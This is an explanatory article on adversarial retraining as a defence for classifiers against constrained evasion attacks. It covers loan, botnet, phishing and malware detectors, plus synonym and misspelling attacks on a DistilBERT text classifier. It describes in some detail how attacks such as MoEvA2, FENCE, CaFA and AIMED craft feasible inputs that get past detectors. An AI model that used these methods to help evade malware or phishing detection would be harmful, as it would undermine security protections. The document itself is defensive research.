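# Adversarial retraining as a defence against constrained evasion attacks on classifiers

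## Evasion attacks, constraints and the idea of retraining

Adversarial retraining is a way to make a trained classifier harder to evade. The defender attacks the classifier, collects the altered inputs it mislabels, adds them to the training data with their correct labels, and trains the classifier again. Researchers have tried the method on loan decisions, botnet traffic, phishing addresses and malware. In each of these fields, an attacker can profit from a wrong label but is limited in how they can alter the input. An altered loan application must still be one that an applicant could submit, and altered malware must still run.

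### The attack and its limits

A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Other software first turns each input, such as a loan application or a file, into a list of numbers called features (for example, the loan amount or how often a program calls a certain system function). The classifier computes a score only from this list. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) uses x for the list of features, h(x) for the score and H(x) for the label, which is 1 if the score reaches a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Label 1 marks the class the attacker wants to escape, such as rejected credit or malware. The lists of numbers make up the feature space, and the files, messages and applications behind them make up the problem space.

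An evasion attack alters an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A poisoning attack instead tampers with the training data, and Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, use this distinction to organise the field. The best-known adversarial examples are pictures. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a network that recognises a panda in one photograph but not in another that looks identical to the human eye.

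Pictures are an easy case for the attacker, because a photograph with slightly different pixels is still a photograph. A loan record is less forgiving. In the lending data that Simonetto and colleagues used, the monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of about $332. An attack that lowers the instalment to $300 without changing the other three numbers might turn a rejection into an approval, but no such loan can exist. Domain constraints are rules like the one that links these four numbers. They include equations between features, upper and lower bounds, and lists of features the attacker cannot change. The features the attacker can change are called mutable. An altered input that satisfies all the stated constraints is called a feasible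 example.

An attack is realistic if its outputs correspond to real objects. Feasibility is a weaker condition, because a feasible example only has to satisfy a list of constraints, and the list holds only what somebody thought to write down. A set of numbers can satisfy the whole list even though no working program has those numbers. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) therefore treat every feasible example as possible in reality only when the list captures the domain's constraints exactly.

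The attacker's other limit is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest distance allowed between the original input and the altered one. That distance can be measured as the largest change to any single feature (the L∞ norm), the sum of the sizes of all the changes (L1), or the straight-line distance (L2). If every feature is a yes or a no, the largest single change is always 1, however many features the attacker flips, so L1 is the useful measure because it counts the flips.

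With δ for the list of changes and Ω for the set of domain constraints, the attacker has to find a δ such that

H(x + δ) ≠ H(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and x + δ satisfies Ω.

The success rate of an attack is the share of attacked inputs for which it meets all of these conditions. Dropping one condition can change the result completely. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a neural network that detects botnet traffic. They first used projected gradient descent, a standard attack from image research that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the classifier's error. For every input, it found a list of numbers that the network mislabelled, but none of these lists was feasible, so its success rate was zero. A search that took account of the constraints then succeeded on every input, which showed that the detector was still vulnerable.

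Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. If the classifier labelled all of them correctly before the attack, robust accuracy and the attack's success rate add up to 100%. Both figures depend on the attack used and its search effort, meaning the steps, queries or computing time allowed per input.

### A detector with one feature

Suppose a malware detector has a single feature, the number of suspicious calls a file makes to the operating system. The benign files in the training data make 1, 2 or 3 such calls, and the malicious ones make 6, 7 or 8. The classifier sets its threshold at 4.5, midway between 3 and 6, and labels everything above it as malicious. It makes no mistakes on its training data.

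Suppose an attacker can remove two calls from a malware file without breaking it. The budget is ε = 2, and the constraints are that the count must be a whole number and cannot be negative. The benign files stay the same because honest programmers have no wish to change their label. The file with 6 calls drops to 4 and evades the detector. The files with 7 and 8 calls drop to 5 and 6 and are still caught, so the success rate is one in three. An attacker who can remove three calls evades with two of the three files, and one who can remove four evades with all of them. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting the classifier's performance as attack strength increases, because testing a single budget can make a fragile classifier look robust.

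Biggio and Roli also object to the habit, which came from image research, of looking for the smallest change that alters the label. An attacker who can remove three calls from the six-call file could stop at 4, just past the threshold, or go on to 3, the same count as an ordinary benign file. To test security, they assume that the attacker will use what the budget allows and aim for the most confident wrong label. Smallest-change attacks are better for measuring how sensitive a classifier is to small changes.

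The two-call attack found one evading file, with 4 calls. The defender adds it to the training data as malicious and retrains the classifier. The benign files still make 1 to 3 calls, the malicious ones now make 4, 6, 7 or 8, and the threshold moves to the new midpoint, 3.5. The defender then runs a fresh attack against this threshold. By removing two calls, the attacker can only bring the six-call file down to 4, which is still above the threshold, so the success rate falls to zero. Few real cases are this simple, because a real detector may have hundreds of features, and blocking one way to evade it can leave others open.

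### Retraining, training and fine-tuning

Three procedures with similar names all train on attacks. The definitions here follow Dyrmishi and colleagues.

In adversarial retraining, the defender attacks a finished model over its training set D, obtains a set Dᵃ of adversarial examples against that model, and then trains the classifier on both sets together. The defender can do this once or in rounds. The procedure doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, so it suits decision trees and random forests (large collections of decision trees) as well as neural networks.

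Adversarial training generates new attacks against the current model throughout training, usually for every batch, the small portion of data on which a neural network makes one update. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that gives a particular model the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses the parameters that make this highest loss as small as possible on average. For images, Mądry and colleagues let S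 contain every change that alters no pixel by more than ε. In a constrained domain S must be smaller, because it may contain only changes that leave the input feasible.

The formula is easy to work through for the one-feature detector. Wherever the threshold lies, the attacker does the most damage by removing two calls from a malicious file, so the malicious class becomes 4, 5 and 6. The threshold that best separates those from 1, 2 and 3 is again 3.5. Retraining and adversarial training agree here only because the worst change does not depend on the model. In a network with many features, the worst change shifts as the parameters do, so examples made against an earlier version become less effective and adversarial training keeps replacing them.

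The formula is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no allowed change produces a wrong label, whatever method the attacker uses. But the guarantee holds only if the inner problem has been solved, and in practice an attack algorithm gives an approximate answer. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that projected gradient descent gets close enough because, in their experiments with images, up to 100,000 random starting points led to much the same loss. Adversarial retraining approximates the maximum much more roughly, using one attack on one fixed model.

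Adversarial retraining also takes much less computation than adversarial training, which on average needs 8 to 10 times as much as ordinary training, according to an estimate cited by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Adversarial fine-tuning is a compromise in which the defender trains for some epochs (passes through the data) on the original examples and then for more epochs on adversarial examples only. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced an attack that makes very small changes to images, includes an early experiment of this type. Five extra epochs on the perturbed images alone, at half the learning rate, could improve the networks' accuracy, but fine-tuning made the networks less robust when the perturbations were too large.

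### From spam filters to malware

The idea is older than the current interest in neural networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied naive Bayes spam filters, which add up the evidence from each word in a message. The simulated spammer could insert up to 20 words typical of legitimate mail. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. The paper then introduced a filter that accounts for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages the spammer could have turned into this one, and adds their probabilities to the evidence that the message is spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate ones, while the ordinary filter had blocked two.

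This test was close to the best case for a defence, because the filter had an exact model of the spammer's costs and strategy, and the spammer followed that model. Biggio and Roli call the filter the first classifier built with evasion in mind and describe it as repeated retraining on simulated attacks. That description fits the paper's further experiment, in which both sides adapt over many rounds, better than it fits the single-round result above. Soon afterwards, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* criticised the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and showed that an attacker can learn enough about a linear filter to evade it without starting from such knowledge. According to Biggio and Roli, real spammers also went beyond changing words in 2005, when they began to put some messages into attached images, which a text filter could not read.

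Two groups discovered adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013, through different lines of research. Biggio's group worked on malware and spam. At the time, some researchers believed that non-linear classifiers resisted evasion. Biggio and Roli recount that the designers of a detector for malicious PDF files reported that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of samples. That attack was too weak. Following the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest, was enough to evade detectors of the same kind.

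The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, was studying what image networks learn. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they reported that imperceptible changes could alter the label a network gave to every image they tried, and that many of the altered images also fooled networks with different settings or different training data. They were also the first to include adversarial examples in a neural network's training, using a pool that they constantly renewed. The test error of a small network on handwritten digits fell below 1.2%, against about 1.3% with the best conventional method they cite. This improvement was on ordinary digits, so it is little evidence of resistance to a new attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then made the approach practical with a fast way of generating the examples.

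In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a domain with real constraints. They trained neural networks on about 129,000 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, described by some 545,000 yes-or-no features. To keep the malware working, their attack could only add features, and only by inserting lines in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Even with a limit of 20 additions, the attack succeeded on roughly 60% to 80% of the malicious apps for most of the networks.

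To defend a trained network, they crafted adversarial apps against it, mixed these with benign apps, and trained the network on the mixture for one more epoch. (By the definitions above, this is somewhere between retraining and fine-tuning.) They then attacked the updated network. With 100 adversarial apps, the success rate against one network fell from 73% to 67%, but with 250 it rose to as much as 79%, which is worse than with no defence. For another network, trained on a higher proportion of malware, the rate fell only with 250 apps, and only from 69% to 68%. The authors concluded that retraining helps, but a gain of a few percentage points from a single round is weak evidence for that.

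Anyone who retrains a classifier has to make three choices. The first is which attacks to train on, since the classifier learns only from the altered inputs that the defender's attack finds. The second is how large a budget to give those attacks. This defence budget need not equal the attack budget, the ε that the attacker has in the test, but the fine-tuning experiments with oversized perturbations show the risk of simply choosing a large one. The third is when to stop. In the Android experiment, going from 100 examples to 250 undid the gain for one network and produced the only gain for another.

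## Specifying the constraints and generating feasible attacks

Before a defender can generate attacks to train on, someone has to write the domain constraints in a form that a program can check. An attack algorithm then has to find altered inputs that satisfy the constraints and still get the wrong label. The defender will train on inputs that no attacker could submit if the constraints are too loose, and will miss some that an attacker could submit if they are too strict.

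### Writing the constraints down

Simonetto and colleagues designed a small language for specifying constraints. Its basic unit is a numeric expression, ψ. This can be a constant, a feature's current value, its value before the attack, or any combination of these by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A constraint, ω, compares two expressions, restricts a feature to a list of values, or joins two constraints with "and" or "or".

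The language can refer to a feature's original value, so it can express limits on the attacker as well as facts about the domain. A feature is immutable if its current value must equal its original value. In the botnet data, the attacker can add connections but cannot reduce their number, so the current number must be at least the original one.

Other constraints set lower and upper bounds, or fix a feature's type (continuous, whole number or category). The rest are relations between features. A relation is linear if it only multiplies features by constants and adds the results. An example is the rule that the bytes sent cannot exceed 1,500 times the number of packets. The loan equation is non-linear because it multiplies features by each other and raises one to the power of another. (The language has no powers, but every loan in the data runs for 36 or 60 months, so repeated multiplication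 does the job.)

The four datasets that Simonetto and colleagues used differ greatly in how tightly these relations confine the attacker:

| Dataset | Features | Relations between features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | 47 | 10, of which 7 non-linear | the instalment equation |
| Botnet traffic (CTU-13) | 756 | 360, of which 34 non-linear | packets of at most 1,500 bytes |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7, of which 3 non-linear | listed imports cannot outnumber total imports |
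| Phishing addresses (URL) | 63 | 14, of which 7 if-then rules | the hostname cannot be longer than the address |

Under the loan equation, an attacker can't change one feature without adjusting at least one other. For the loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, the instalment I is $332.14. If the attacker lowers the amount L to $9,000 and keeps the rate R and the term T the same, I must fall to $298.93. An attack that changes only L leaves I at $332.14, which makes the record infeasible even though each value is plausible on its own.

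The exact instalment is 332.1431..., so a record that rounds it to the nearest cent fails a test for exact equality. The defender needs a small tolerance for this equation, or the constraints will reject genuine loans. Running all the constraints on the training data is a simple way to catch such mistakes, because every genuine record should pass.

### Turning constraints into penalties

A yes-or-no check doesn't help an algorithm improve an input that fails. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate each constraint into a penalty, a number that is zero when the input satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. In this table, "abs" means the size of a difference regardless of its sign, and τ is a tiny positive number.

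| Constraint | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | abs(ψ₁ − ψ₂) | instalment 332.14 where the equation gives 298.93: 33.21 |
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) | 12 open accounts out of a total of 10: 2 |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ) | 10 < 10: τ |
| ψ is one of ψ₁ … ψₖ | the smallest abs(ψ − ψᵢ) | a term of 40 months where only 36 and 60 exist: 4 |
| ω₁ and ω₂ | the sum of the two penalties | the 12 accounts and the 40 months: 2 + 4 = 6 |
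| ω₁ or ω₂ | the smaller of the two penalties | T = 36 or T = 60, at 40 months: min(4, 20) = 4 |

The total penalty of an input is the sum over all constraints, and a feasible example has a total of zero.

Some of these penalties are non-convex, with separate minima, so an algorithm that only takes steps that reduce the penalty can miss allowed values. For example, the penalty on the loan term is zero at 36 and 60 months, which are both allowed, but rises to 12 at 48 months. Starting from 40 months, the algorithm moves back to 36 and never reaches 60.

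If-then rules can also produce penalties that are far too small. In the phishing data, an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. The formula for this rule requires the count of "http" to be at most 0 or the count of slashes to be above 0. An address with one "http" and no slash breaks the rule completely, but its penalty is only min(1, τ) = τ. A defender who allows half a cent of tolerance on the loan equation therefore cannot apply the same tolerance to the total penalty, because violations like this one would be accepted.

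### Why plain PGD finds nothing feasible

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack from image research, repeats a single step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇l))

∇l is the gradient of the loss, α is the step size, and Π projects the result back within the perturbation budget. The attack needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters, to compute the gradient. The formula keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every mutable feature moves up or down by the same amount.

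Suppose that loan amounts in the data span $40,000 and instalments span $1,500, and that the software scales both features to between 0 and 1. If lowering either one helps the attacker, a step of 0.01 cuts the loan by $400 and the instalment by $15. The equation requires the instalment to fall by $13.29, so the record is infeasible by $1.71 even though both features moved in the right direction. The other relations fail in the same way, because a step that treats each feature separately will satisfy an equation between them only by coincidence.

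This is why plain PGD scored 0% on both neural networks in the experiments by Simonetto and colleagues. It changed the label of 22.2% of the loan applications and all the botnet inputs, but no altered input satisfied the constraints. Extra iterations made no difference because the loss does not depend on the constraints.

Simonetto and colleagues also tried using PGD to find a misclassified input and then a mathematical solver to find the nearest feasible one. The solver found a feasible input within the budget for every botnet example and for 2.43% of the loan applications, but the classifier labelled all of them correctly. The solver did not take the classifier into account, so its changes to the inputs reversed the misclassification.

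Ignoring the constraints matters less when they are loose. Against a random forest trained on the phishing addresses, an attack that ignored the constraints still satisfied them in 84% of cases. It succeeded on 8.5% of the addresses, compared with 31.89% for a search that accounted for them.

### Putting the penalty in the loss

Constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD), the first of two attacks that Simonetto and colleagues built, subtracts the penalties from the loss it maximises:

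maximise l(h(x + δ), y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

At each iteration, the algorithm computes the gradient of this combined quantity and takes a signed step. The gradient leaves out the non-convex penalties, so a repair function then directly adjusts the features in the corresponding constraints. Finally, the algorithm clips the result to the budget.

At L = 9,000 and I = 332.14, the loan penalty contributes a gradient of magnitude 1 towards lowering the instalment but only about 0.033 towards raising the loan amount, because an extra dollar of loan adds about three cents to the instalment. If the classifier's gradient towards raising the instalment is larger than 1, the signed step raises the instalment and the violation grows.

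The loan results suggest that satisfying the constraints and causing a misclassification interfere with each other. C-PGD produced inputs that satisfied the constraints for 61.68% of the applications and inputs that were misclassified for 22.03%, but inputs that met both conditions for only 9.85%. If the two outcomes were independent, the expected rate would be about 13.6%. C-PGD never succeeded on the botnet data, which Simonetto and colleagues attribute to the 360 constraints, whose gradients are summed and often conflict. Doubling the iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the success rate on loans to only 10.75% and left it at zero on botnet traffic.

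Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy redesigned the gradient attack as CAPGD in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024). CAPGD starts once from the original input and once from a random point nearby. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and carries some of each step over into the next. At every iteration, it repairs any equation that has a single feature on its left-hand side by setting that feature to the value of the right-hand side. For the loan, it sets I to 298.93. The repair handles only equations. It can also take the input over the budget, so the algorithm has to pull the input back afterwards.

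The repair mattered only on the loan data. Against TabNet, a neural network design for tabular data, CAPGD reduced robust accuracy on loans to 6.3% with the repair and to only 30.4% without it. CAPGD also succeeded on 6,597 inputs on which C-PGD and another gradient attack both failed.

That comparison probably exaggerates how weak C-PGD is. C-PGD cuts its step size tenfold at fixed points in the run, and both it and CAPGD had only ten iterations in this test, compared with the 1,000 C-PGD had in the earlier experiments. In a run of ten iterations, the schedule's formula cuts the step size at every iteration, so C-PGD could hardly move after the first few. However, neither version solves the problem of many constraints, since CAPGD also failed on the botnet data against all five networks.

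### Searching without gradients

MoEvA2, the other attack from 2021, replaces the gradient with a genetic algorithm. It needs only the score h(x) that the classifier gives to each input, which is called grey-box access, so it also works on random forests. The attacker must still know the features and the constraints. The search runs as follows:

1. The algorithm fills a population with copies of the original input. Random inputs worked less well in preliminary tests, because the original already satisfies the constraints.
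2. It picks pairs of parents at random and builds children that take some feature values from one parent and some from the other.
3. It randomly alters the mutable features of the children, keeping each feature within its own bounds.
4. It computes three numbers for every candidate: the classifier's score, the distance from the original, and the total penalty. Lower is better for all three.
5. It keeps the best candidates and returns to step 2 until it has completed a set number of generations.

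"Best" needs a definition when there are three objectives. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. Suppose the classifier rejects loans with a score of 0.5 or more, and the population contains these four candidates:

| Candidate | Score | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the original) | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 33 |
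| C | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0 |
| D | 0.52 | 0.13 | 5 |

MoEvA2 discards D first because C dominates it. None of the other three dominates another. C is a successful attack if the budget is at least 0.12. B describes an impossible loan, but MoEvA2 keeps it because its score and distance are lower than C's. B's children may inherit the low score without the violation. A gradient attack follows one path and can get stuck when penalties conflict, whereas MoEvA2 keeps many partial solutions and can combine them.

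This worked well on the neural networks, with success rates of 97.48% on loans and 100% on botnet traffic. On the random forests, the success rate ranged from 5.41% on botnet traffic to 41.51% on loans. These rates may be lower because a forest's score changes in jumps, so small alterations often leave it unchanged and give the search no guidance.

MoEvA2's main drawback is that it is slow, and stopping it early can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. On the botnet-detection network, its success rate was 12.92% after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000.

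Running the search for longer can also lower the success rate. When Simonetto and colleagues attacked another network on the loan data, the success rate peaked at about 100 generations and then declined. The population holds a limited number of candidates, and once none dominates another, the algorithm has to discard some that are already successful attacks. With ten times as many candidates, the decline disappeared, but the search took 3.4 times as long. Saving every successful example as soon as it appears should avoid the problem with less computation.

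### Running the cheap attack first

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every input, then runs MoEvA2 on those where CAPGD failed. Before it accepts an example, it checks the label, the budget and the constraints. CAPGD needs white-box access, and MoEvA2 needs the classifier's scores.

The two stages find different examples. In the tests by Simonetto and colleagues, CAPGD succeeded on 477 inputs where neither MoEvA2 nor a graph-based search did, and MoEvA2 on 953 where the other two failed. Against TabTransformer, another network for tabular data, the attacks on phishing addresses gave these results:

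| Attack | Robust accuracy left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CAPGD | 10.9% | 1 second |
| MoEvA2 | 18.2% | 75 seconds |
| CAA | 8.9% | 17 seconds |

CAA has no advantage over MoEvA2 when its gradient attack never works. On botnet traffic, it was exactly as effective as MoEvA2 and took slightly longer. Two of the five networks lost no accuracy at the standard budget, although this does not rule out a successful attack.

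The attack also depends on constraints that are consistent with each other. On the loan data, raising the budget from 1 to 5 increased one network's robust accuracy from 38.5% to 48.9%. An attacker with a larger budget can still make every change available with a smaller one, so the network cannot have become more robust. Simonetto and colleagues warn that conflicts between bounds and relations can produce invalid examples at large budgets. The loan bounds could plausibly cause such conflicts, since they come from the lowest and highest value of each feature separately. A loan with the largest amount and the highest interest rate may need an instalment larger than any in the data. In that case, the algorithm cannot satisfy both the instalment equation and the instalment's upper bound.

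### Changing linked features together

The attack in *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) also follows the gradient of a neural network, but it keeps the input feasible at every step instead of using penalties.

At each iteration, FENCE picks the mutable feature with the largest gradient. If no other feature depends on it, FENCE changes it alone. Otherwise the feature belongs to a family, a group of features that have to change together. FENCE changes the family's representative feature first, then recalculates the rest with an update function. If the result is outside the budget, FENCE keeps halving the change to the representative and recalculating the rest until the result is within the budget. It then moves on to other features, and stops when the label changes or it reaches the iteration limit.

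For the loan, L could be the representative and I the dependent feature. Suppose the gradient step would cut L by $1,000, but the budget allows a cut of only $600. FENCE tries $1,000, halves it to $500, and sets L to $9,500 and I to $315.54. The equation holds throughout, so there is no penalty that the classifier's gradient could outweigh.

Chernikova and Oprea used the method on botnet traffic from the same CTU-13 collection. Their features summarise the traffic on each network port, with totals, minimums and maximums for packets, bytes and connection times. The features of each port form a family, whose representative is the number of packets the attacker sends in a connection. The attacker can only add traffic, and sends it to outside addresses they control, so the malware's existing activity continues. In one successful attack, FENCE added 12 connections on port 443, the usual port for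 secure web traffic, with packets of 1,292 bytes each. At a Euclidean distance of 16, the attack succeeded on 99% of the malicious examples.

This reliability requires a person to define, for each application, the families, their representatives, the update functions and the procedure that turns the features back into raw data. The method is also awkward when a feature appears in several relations, because recalculating it for one can break another. Like C-PGD, FENCE needs gradients, although Chernikova and Oprea also tested attackers who build a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting examples against the real one.

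### Learning the constraints from data

Writing constraints by hand takes domain knowledge and patience. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them automatically, using a method from database research. The method produces denial constraints, each listing conditions that should never all hold for a pair of records. The attack holds one of the two records fixed, which turns a denial constraint into a rule about single inputs. For example, a web page cannot have 100% empty links and 20% links to other sites.

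The mining software accepts a constraint even if up to 1% of the training data violates it, so that a few corrupt records cannot hide a real rule. Ben-Tov and colleagues then ranked the constraints and kept the best. They judged the result by two measures. Completeness is the share of genuine records that satisfy the constraints, and soundness is the share of deliberately corrupted records that the constraints reject. On a bank's marketing data, the numbers were:

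| Constraints kept | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the set of 5,000, which wrongly rejects more than one genuine record in ten and misses a quarter of the corrupted ones.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because some of the rules used to generate the corrupted records describe patterns in the data rather than real limits. One rule says that every student is single and at most 35 years old, and another that every client in an administrative job has secondary education. Nearly all the bank's clients fit both rules, but nothing prevents a 40-year-old student from opening an account. A defender who relies on such rules will miss feasible attacks that break them. Bounds taken from the training data carry the same risk, since a future applicant may ask for more than any previous one.

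Once the constraints are specified, CaFA attacks in two stages. Its gradient attack, TabPGD, takes steps in proportion to each feature's range, rounds whole-number features, and switches categories only when the accumulated gradient favours another one. By default, it changes no numerical feature by more than a thirtieth of its range. An optional extension reruns the attack many times, each time freezing the feature that contributed least, so the final example changes fewer features and takes the attacker less effort.

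In the second stage, a logic solver changes the example to satisfy the mined constraints. CaFA limits the solver to changing some of the features and searches for the smallest number that is enough. The same kind of repair failed for PGD, but TabPGD's examples are already close to feasible, so the repair is less likely to undo the attack. On three datasets, CaFA found feasible evasions for more inputs than PGD, C-PGD or MoEvA2, in about the same running time as PGD. It needs white-box access to a neural network and a sample of data from which to mine constraints.

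### Feasible numbers and real objects

All five methods (C-PGD, MoEvA2, CAA, FENCE and CaFA) search for feasible feature vectors, but the attacker needs a real object in the problem space.

An attack on malware data can satisfy a specified constraint and still produce a program that doesn't run. Simonetto and colleagues used 24,222 features, treated 88 of them as immutable, and specified seven relations between features. One relation compares the listed imports, the outside functions that a program uses, with the total number of imports. An attack can delete an import and lower the total by one without breaking this rule, but if the program calls the deleted function, it no longer runs. MoEvA2's success rate of 39.3% on this dataset was measured on lists of feature values, and nobody built the corresponding programs.

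An object may also exist but be useless to the attacker. A loan record with a higher income can satisfy every equation and describe a real person other than the one applying. A phishing page without its login form may be classified as legitimate, but it can no longer steal a password.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether attack outputs could be turned into real pages, starting from 11 phishing pages that were recently active on the web. They computed each page's features, ran several attacks, and edited the page and its address by hand, using the outputs as a guide. The best attacks produced working pages that evaded the detector for six of the 11 sites (about 55%). Adding the mined constraints did not improve on the version of CaFA that only changed as few features as possible. The mined set included obvious rules, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but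 missed subtler ones relating the proportions of different kinds of links. The solver therefore satisfied the mined rules while breaking others that the set lacked. Eleven pages are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a "feasible" output can be impossible to build.

FENCE comes closer to real objects on botnet traffic because each change corresponds to an action the attacker can take, such as opening connections or sending packets. This requires the raw data. Chernikova and Oprea had only the computed features for their other application, a detector of malicious web domains, so they could enforce the mathematical relations but could not reconstruct the traffic.

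Problem-space attacks edit the file or message itself and then compute its features, so their outputs are real as long as the edits preserve what the object does. But each domain needs its own set of safe edits, and producing and checking whole files takes much more computation than changing numbers. A defender who cannot do this for every training example can still take a small sample of feature-space outputs and try to build real files or messages with those features by hand, since each failure reveals a constraint missing from the list.

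## Choosing which attacks to train on

The obvious choice is to train on the attack the classifier will face. If malware writers edit working files until one evades the detector, the defender can make the same edits and train on the results. But this is slow, because a realistic example can take most of a minute to make and the defender needs hundreds or thousands of them, while an attacker needs only one file that gets through. Plain PGD is far faster, but it can produce examples that no real file could match, so the defender needs to know whether training on them also helps the classifier resist realistic attacks.

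### What a realistic example costs

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on short texts, botnet traffic and Windows malware. They first timed the attacks:

| Domain | Attack | Realistic | Seconds per example | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | no | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS | yes | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler | yes | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Botnet | PGD | no | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet | FENCE | yes | 0.95 | 7.9 |
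| Malware | PGD | no | 0.002 | 1 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | no | 36 | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED | yes | 45.3 | 22,650 |

For the 1,500 malware examples in their main experiment, these times come to 3 seconds with PGD, 15 hours with MoEvA2 and 19 hours with AIMED. Replacing AIMED with MoEvA2 therefore saves only about a fifth of the time here.

Some attacks also take more work to set up. PGD comes with standard software libraries, but AIMED needs an isolated virtual machine because it produces live malware and runs it.

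### Cheap and realistic attacks compared

For the text experiments, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, offensive tweets and news stories. The TextFooler attack replaces influential words with synonyms, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". The DeepWordBug attack changes single letters, giving "pKorly executed comedy". An attacker could easily post misspelt text, so "unrealistic" here means easy to detect. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.31% of TextFooler's.

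They fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the original texts and four on adversarial ones, then attacked it with TextFooler and with PWWS, another synonym attack that they had not used in training. Robust accuracy was:

| Texts | Attack in the test | No adversarial examples | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
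| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| Tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| News | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

Training on TextFooler worked better than training on DeepWordBug in every case. Training on DeepWordBug gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler did when the models were tested against PWWS, and 12% to 31% when they were tested against TextFooler. The PWWS rows are the fairer comparison, because a model trained on TextFooler has an advantage when it is tested against the same attack.

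The botnet result was very different. Dyrmishi and colleagues adversarially trained neural networks on traffic from three botnet families, using either PGD or FENCE. Again, none of the PGD examples were feasible, while all the FENCE examples were. In the results table, robust accuracy against FENCE attacks is 100% for both kinds of training on all three families. Without adversarial training, it is 0% for Neris, 84.85% for Rbot and 70.84% for Virut.

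Retraining with PGD also harmed ordinary detection less than retraining with FENCE. On Virut, the ROC AUC (a measure of how well the scores separate the two classes, where 50% is chance) fell from 79.96% to 78.75% with PGD and to 71.91% with FENCE. This may be because PGD stopped as soon as an example changed the label, which kept the training examples mild.

The paper's botnet figures do not all agree. Its text has PGD raising robust accuracy by 96% and FENCE by 95.30%, and elsewhere mentions a robust accuracy of 99.70%. Every version puts PGD at least level with FENCE, so the comparison survives. A more serious limitation is that FENCE and PGD both follow gradients. A network whose gradients had become uninformative could stop both and still be open to a search that doesn't use them. (Simonetto and colleagues did try a mixed test of this kind, training on C-PGD and attacking with MoEvA2.)

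For malware, the classifier was a random forest, and the realistic attack was AIMED. AIMED uses a genetic algorithm to edit a Windows program, runs each variant in a sandbox to check that it still works, and then submits it to the classifier. PGD cannot attack a forest directly, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran it on a neural network trained on the same files. They retrained the forest on 1,500 examples from each attack, including a version of MoEvA2 with its constraints switched off:

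| Retrained on | Share satisfying the listed constraints | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | – | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 2% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.24% |

With about 1,069 test files, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 percentage points, so only the AIMED result is clearly different from no defence. MoEvA2's examples satisfied every listed constraint, but retraining on them had no clear effect.

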